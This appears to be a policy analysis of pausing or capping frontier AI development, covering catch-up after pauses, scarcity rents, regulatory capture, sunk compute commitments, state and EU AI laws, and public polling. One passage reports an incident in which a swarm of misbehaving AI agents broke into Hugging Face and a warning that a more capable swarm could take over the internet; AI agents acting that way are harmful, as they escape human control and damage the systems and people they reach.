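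Governments can limit stockpiling by giving little notice. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after officials filed it for public inspection, with a 30-day exception for some shipments already on their way. But the short notice also left honest companies almost no time to comment or adjust.

No government has yet capped training, so a rush to train before a deadline is still a prediction. But if a cap on research compute began in January, a company would have a clear incentive to do as much research as it could in December, and it could postpone customer work that the cap did not limit. Applying the cap to average use over a period that included the months before January would remove much of the advantage.

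There is also no good evidence that companies catch up rapidly after a pause. OpenAI's forced pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining are too recent to show how much of the lost time each company will recover. Their competitors also carried on, which a general pause would prevent. Rapid catch-up is still plausible, because methods could improve during a pause and companies could buy more chips. If a company doubled its chips during a year-long pause while methods became six times as efficient, its first training run afterwards could be equivalent to one 12 times as large as before. A government could prevent some of this by limiting chip purchases and research into methods during the pause.

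Suppose developers make up eight months of lost progress after a 12-month pause. The remaining delay is only four months, but defenders have still had a full year to fix software and prepare for the next models. During the catch-up, they will have less time than usual to deal with each new ability. A pause followed by rapid catch-up therefore helps more with dangers that people can already see than with those that appear only with the next models.

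## Who gains, who loses, and which rules survive politics?

A pause helps defenders only if a government adopts it and keeps it in force. In climate policy, Green and Denniss (2018) argue that limits on the supply of fossil fuels have political advantages over limits on demand. Voters can picture a coal mine more easily than a tonne of carbon dioxide, and they probably expect the mining company to bear the cost of closing it. Foreign governments can check whether a mine has closed more easily than they can measure emissions from hundreds of factories, which makes international promises more credible. A ban on new mines can also split the industry, because it protects the owners of existing ones.

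Green and Denniss say the idea about who seems to pay is a hypothesis that still needs testing, and they want limits on both supply and demand. AI is a rough test of their claims because governments have now tried to pass rules on both production and use.

### How can a limit raise profits?

Suppose AI companies sell 60 units of service at a price of 10, which just covers their costs, including a normal return. A cap cuts sales to 54 units, and customers bid the price up to 12. The companies' costs are still 10 a unit, so they earn an extra profit, called a scarcity rent, of 2 a unit, or 108 in total.

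Who receives the 108 depends on how the government distributes permits. If it gives them away in proportion to past sales, the established companies keep the money, and a startup has to buy permits from its competitors. If it auctions them, companies will bid up to 2 a unit and the government collects the 108. Output falls by the same amount either way, but established companies have good reason to lobby for free permits.

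A limit on AI research would probably make AI cheaper to use at first, because companies would serve customers with more compute. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, a company under the cap uses 2.7 times as much compute for this. The company with the best model could still gain, because it could spend less on a successor and sell its current model for longer before a better one replaced it. It would lose this advantage if a competitor not covered by the limit overtook it.

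### The calls for slower development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, but argued that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that society might need the option to buy time.

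Company leaders were also becoming more open to slowing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

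Amodei proposed in an essay that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

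David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an industry to shape regulation for its own benefit. Sacks would accept voluntary restraint as proof of sincerity, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees an industry that regulates itself as part of the problem. Karpf thinks Anthropic should not set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

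Amodei's essay gives both critics some grounds for suspicion. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. Agreements between rivals to hold back new products raise concerns under competition law because they can protect profits at customers' expense. But a sincere company that feared losing to less careful rivals would ask for the same help, so the request is weak evidence of motive.

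The companies' unilateral actions are better evidence. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and its six-week delay in pretraining probably put it at some disadvantage. But a delay like that is easier for a leader to absorb than for a follower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, though outsiders can't know what it would otherwise have earned.

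The industry soon moved from promising to slow down to promising to supervise itself. On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, Amodei called for legislation including speed limits, but still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

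### Which designs would cost the signatories money?

The charge of capture is easier to judge for a particular rule than for a general appeal.

| Design | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Free permits based on past compute | Established developers | Startups and customers |
| Auctioned permits or a compute tax | The public budget | Large developers |
| Expensive tests for every developer | Large developers | Startups |
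| Expensive tests above a high revenue threshold | Developers below it | Large developers |
| Research cap on the largest developers only | Followers outside the cap | The leaders |
| Limits on chip exports | Domestic buyers of chips | Chip sellers and foreign buyers |

Suppose a required set of tests costs $20 million a year. A company with $100 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of it on the tests. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate it would spend about 0.03 per cent of its annual revenue. California's revenue threshold avoids much of this disparity.

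Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed mandatory outside tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that failed. For products built with AI, such as new drugs, Amodei worries more about regulators being too slow than about them missing important risks. This division suits his company, Anthropic, which sells models and gains customers when downstream products succeed. But it also puts the strictest rules on Anthropic's own part of the industry.

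The level of the threshold would largely determine which developers bear the burden. A threshold of 10^26 operations would apparently miss most recent Claude models, while a much lower one would also cover small competitors unless the law exempted them based on revenue.

Rules on production have split the AI industry, as Green and Denniss would predict. Anthropic supports strict controls on chip exports, which leave more chips for American developers. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argued against tighter controls. Many startup investors prefer rules on use. These divisions help legislators find allies, but each ally will push for the rules that suit it best.

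### Money already committed

Green and Denniss warn that a company will keep using equipment it has already paid for even after a new rule makes the original investment a mistake. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, earns $4 billion a year and lasts five years. Ignoring interest, it makes a total profit of $5 billion. Suppose a rule would then cut its revenue to $2.5 billion a year. If the government announces the rule before construction, nobody builds the data centre, because it would lose $2.5 billion. If the government introduces it after construction, the data centre stays open, because it still earns $1.5 billion a year more than it costs to run.

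Delaying the rule also strengthens the opposition. Before construction, the rule costs the investor the $5 billion it hoped to make. Afterwards it costs $7.5 billion, half of what the finished building would have earned, so the owner has more reason to fight the rule.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would be roughly $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year.

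A company may be able to cancel its contract or resell the compute, so a commitment is not yet a sunk cost. But Anthropic will want to use whatever compute it must still pay for. A rule that limited its total compute would leave it paying for idle chips, while a cap on research would let it sell the freed compute to customers if enough of them wanted it. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to prefer a research cap to a limit on chips, and to withdraw its support for pacing if revenue grows too slowly to cover its bills.

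Lock-in should fade sooner for chips than for coal mines, because chips lose much of their value within a few years. But companies keep signing new contracts, so a legislature that waits will probably face more opposition.

### Why do small compliance costs meet broad resistance?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. On this view, ten developers facing a cap should lobby much harder than a million employers who must each spend $2,000 a year checking their hiring software.

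Yet the employers' costs total $2 billion a year, and many employers already belong to chambers of commerce and trade associations that employ lobbyists for other purposes. A million employers also averages about 2,300 per congressional district, whereas the frontier developers are concentrated in a few districts. The people such a rule protects are harder to mobilise, because an applicant rejected by biased software seldom finds out why.

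Rules on use also annoy honest businesses, because they have to fill in the forms while criminals ignore the rules. An employer sees the cost in its budget every year. By contrast, few people would notice if a limit on development delayed a better model by six months. This fits Green and Denniss's hypothesis that people notice the burden of a limit less when the limit applies further from them in the supply chain.

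### What happened to the rules?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued those that didn't comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings.

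Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a lighter production control, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also ignores the setting in which a model is used, which was his objection to the earlier bill, but it mostly requires developers to publish their plans and report incidents. Two weeks later, he vetoed a rule on use, SB 7, which covered how employers use software to manage and dismiss workers. He objected partly because it would have required notices from businesses using innocuous tools.

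New York's RAISE Act also became less strict. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. According to Amodei, Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois.

Broad duties on the use of AI have been harder to pass and put into effect. Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed with reservations in May 2024, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. At a special session in August 2025, negotiators failed to agree on how to divide liability between developers and deployers. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, which gave opponents another regular session to seek changes. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar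 bill in March 2025. Texas legislators abandoned the impact assessments in HB 1709 and passed a law aimed mainly at intentional misuse.

In the EU, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and the amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties by 16 months. It kept the duties on general-purpose models and banned nudification apps. The American Take It Down Act, another narrow rule on sexual images, passed the House of Representatives 409 to 2.

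| Rule | Who bears the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | A few developers, heavily | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers, lightly | In force |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Mostly a small number of developers | In force |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Many providers and deployers | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Many developers and deployers | Start postponed in 2025 |
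| California's SB 7 | Many employers | Vetoed in 2025 |
| EU ban on nudification apps | A few sellers with little public support | In force |

How many businesses must pay, and how much each pays, seem to explain these outcomes better than whether the rule covers production or use. Seven rules are too few to prove this, and each faced different political conditions. Survival is also a poor measure of a rule's value, since SB 53 may have passed because it requires so little.

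American chip controls are a partial exception, since they are strict and have lasted. Much of the burden falls on foreign buyers, who can't vote in American elections. Green and Denniss make the same point about limits on fuel that a country exports. The Commerce Department can change the controls without a new vote in Congress, so they survive, but companies find them hard to predict. Since July 2025 Washington has loosened them twice and then tightened them.

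### Can Congress override the states?

Companies that dislike state rules can ask Congress to preempt them, which means replacing them with a single national rule or with none. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters later failed to attach an override to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

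By September 2026, senators were discussing what to offer in return for an override. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that could require government approval before the launch of certain models. A House committee was reviewing a bipartisan bill on safety duties for frontier developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced AI development.

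A large developer might accept one strict federal rule to avoid many different state ones, so preempting state laws could win industry support for a release condition. If preemption also removed state laws on uses of AI, such as hiring or chatbots, the people those laws protect could lose out. In early December 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both still stood.

### Does a limit on production suit a treaty?

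Foreign inspectors can find large clusters of chips more easily than millions of users, which supports Green and Denniss's claim about international agreements. A treaty on the share of compute used for research would be much harder to check, because outsiders can't see what a data centre's chips are doing.

Fear of China also affects rules on production more than rules on use. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. But New York can require audits of hiring software whatever China does, because the audits benefit its own job applicants. Controls on production may be better suited to a treaty than rules on use, but they are also more dependent on having one.

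After China's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can build some trust, but it does not limit what either country develops.

### What does the public want?

In a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

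These answers don't show whether people would rather limit development or use. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers slightly better evidence. It found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent more about AI agents acting on their own. Yet 86 per cent wanted developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. At least 38 per cent of respondents must therefore worry more about misuse and still want standards for developers. The poll also found that 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

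*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory standards for developers to leaving all responsibility with users by 78 per cent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its question mentioned biological weapons and loss of human control, which probably raised support for standards. More importantly, the option that left responsibility with users involved no regulation, so the result is little evidence of whether voters would prefer standards to a well-enforced rule on use. Only 16 per cent of voters in the same poll would bar states from regulating AI.

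*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which people saw pairs of proposals. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The experiment did not vary whether a rule applied to development or use, so that comparison still needs a direct test.

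Voters seem less worried about losing to China than many politicians are. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, found that they consistently chose regulation even if America might lose its lead. But broad support for regulation doesn't mean many people will vote on the issue. Third Way's *Proceed with Caution* finds that voters care most about threats to their families, finances and personal information, and less about the pace of development. Green and Denniss argue that a coal mine makes the harm from fuel easier to picture, but with AI, people can often picture the use more easily, such as a fake nude of a classmate.

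Data centres are the part of AI production that voters can see. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 61 per cent of Americans opposed one near their home in the summer of 2026, up 12 points in four months, though their broader views of AI had hardly changed. Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) describes a survey that found less opposition, with 38 per cent supporting a data centre near their home and 34 per cent opposing it, though nearly half backed a temporary ban on construction. Wording matters, because the AI Policy Institute found that opposition fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the data centre came with safety rules.

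Much of this opposition has little to do with dangerous models. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) finds that electricity use is the biggest concern. Green and Denniss would count this as a strength, since people who object to a mine for local reasons can still help a climate policy pass. But local support can be fragile. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a closed mill in Jay. New Orleans adopted a one-year ban, but a company that can't build there can build in another state and train the same model.
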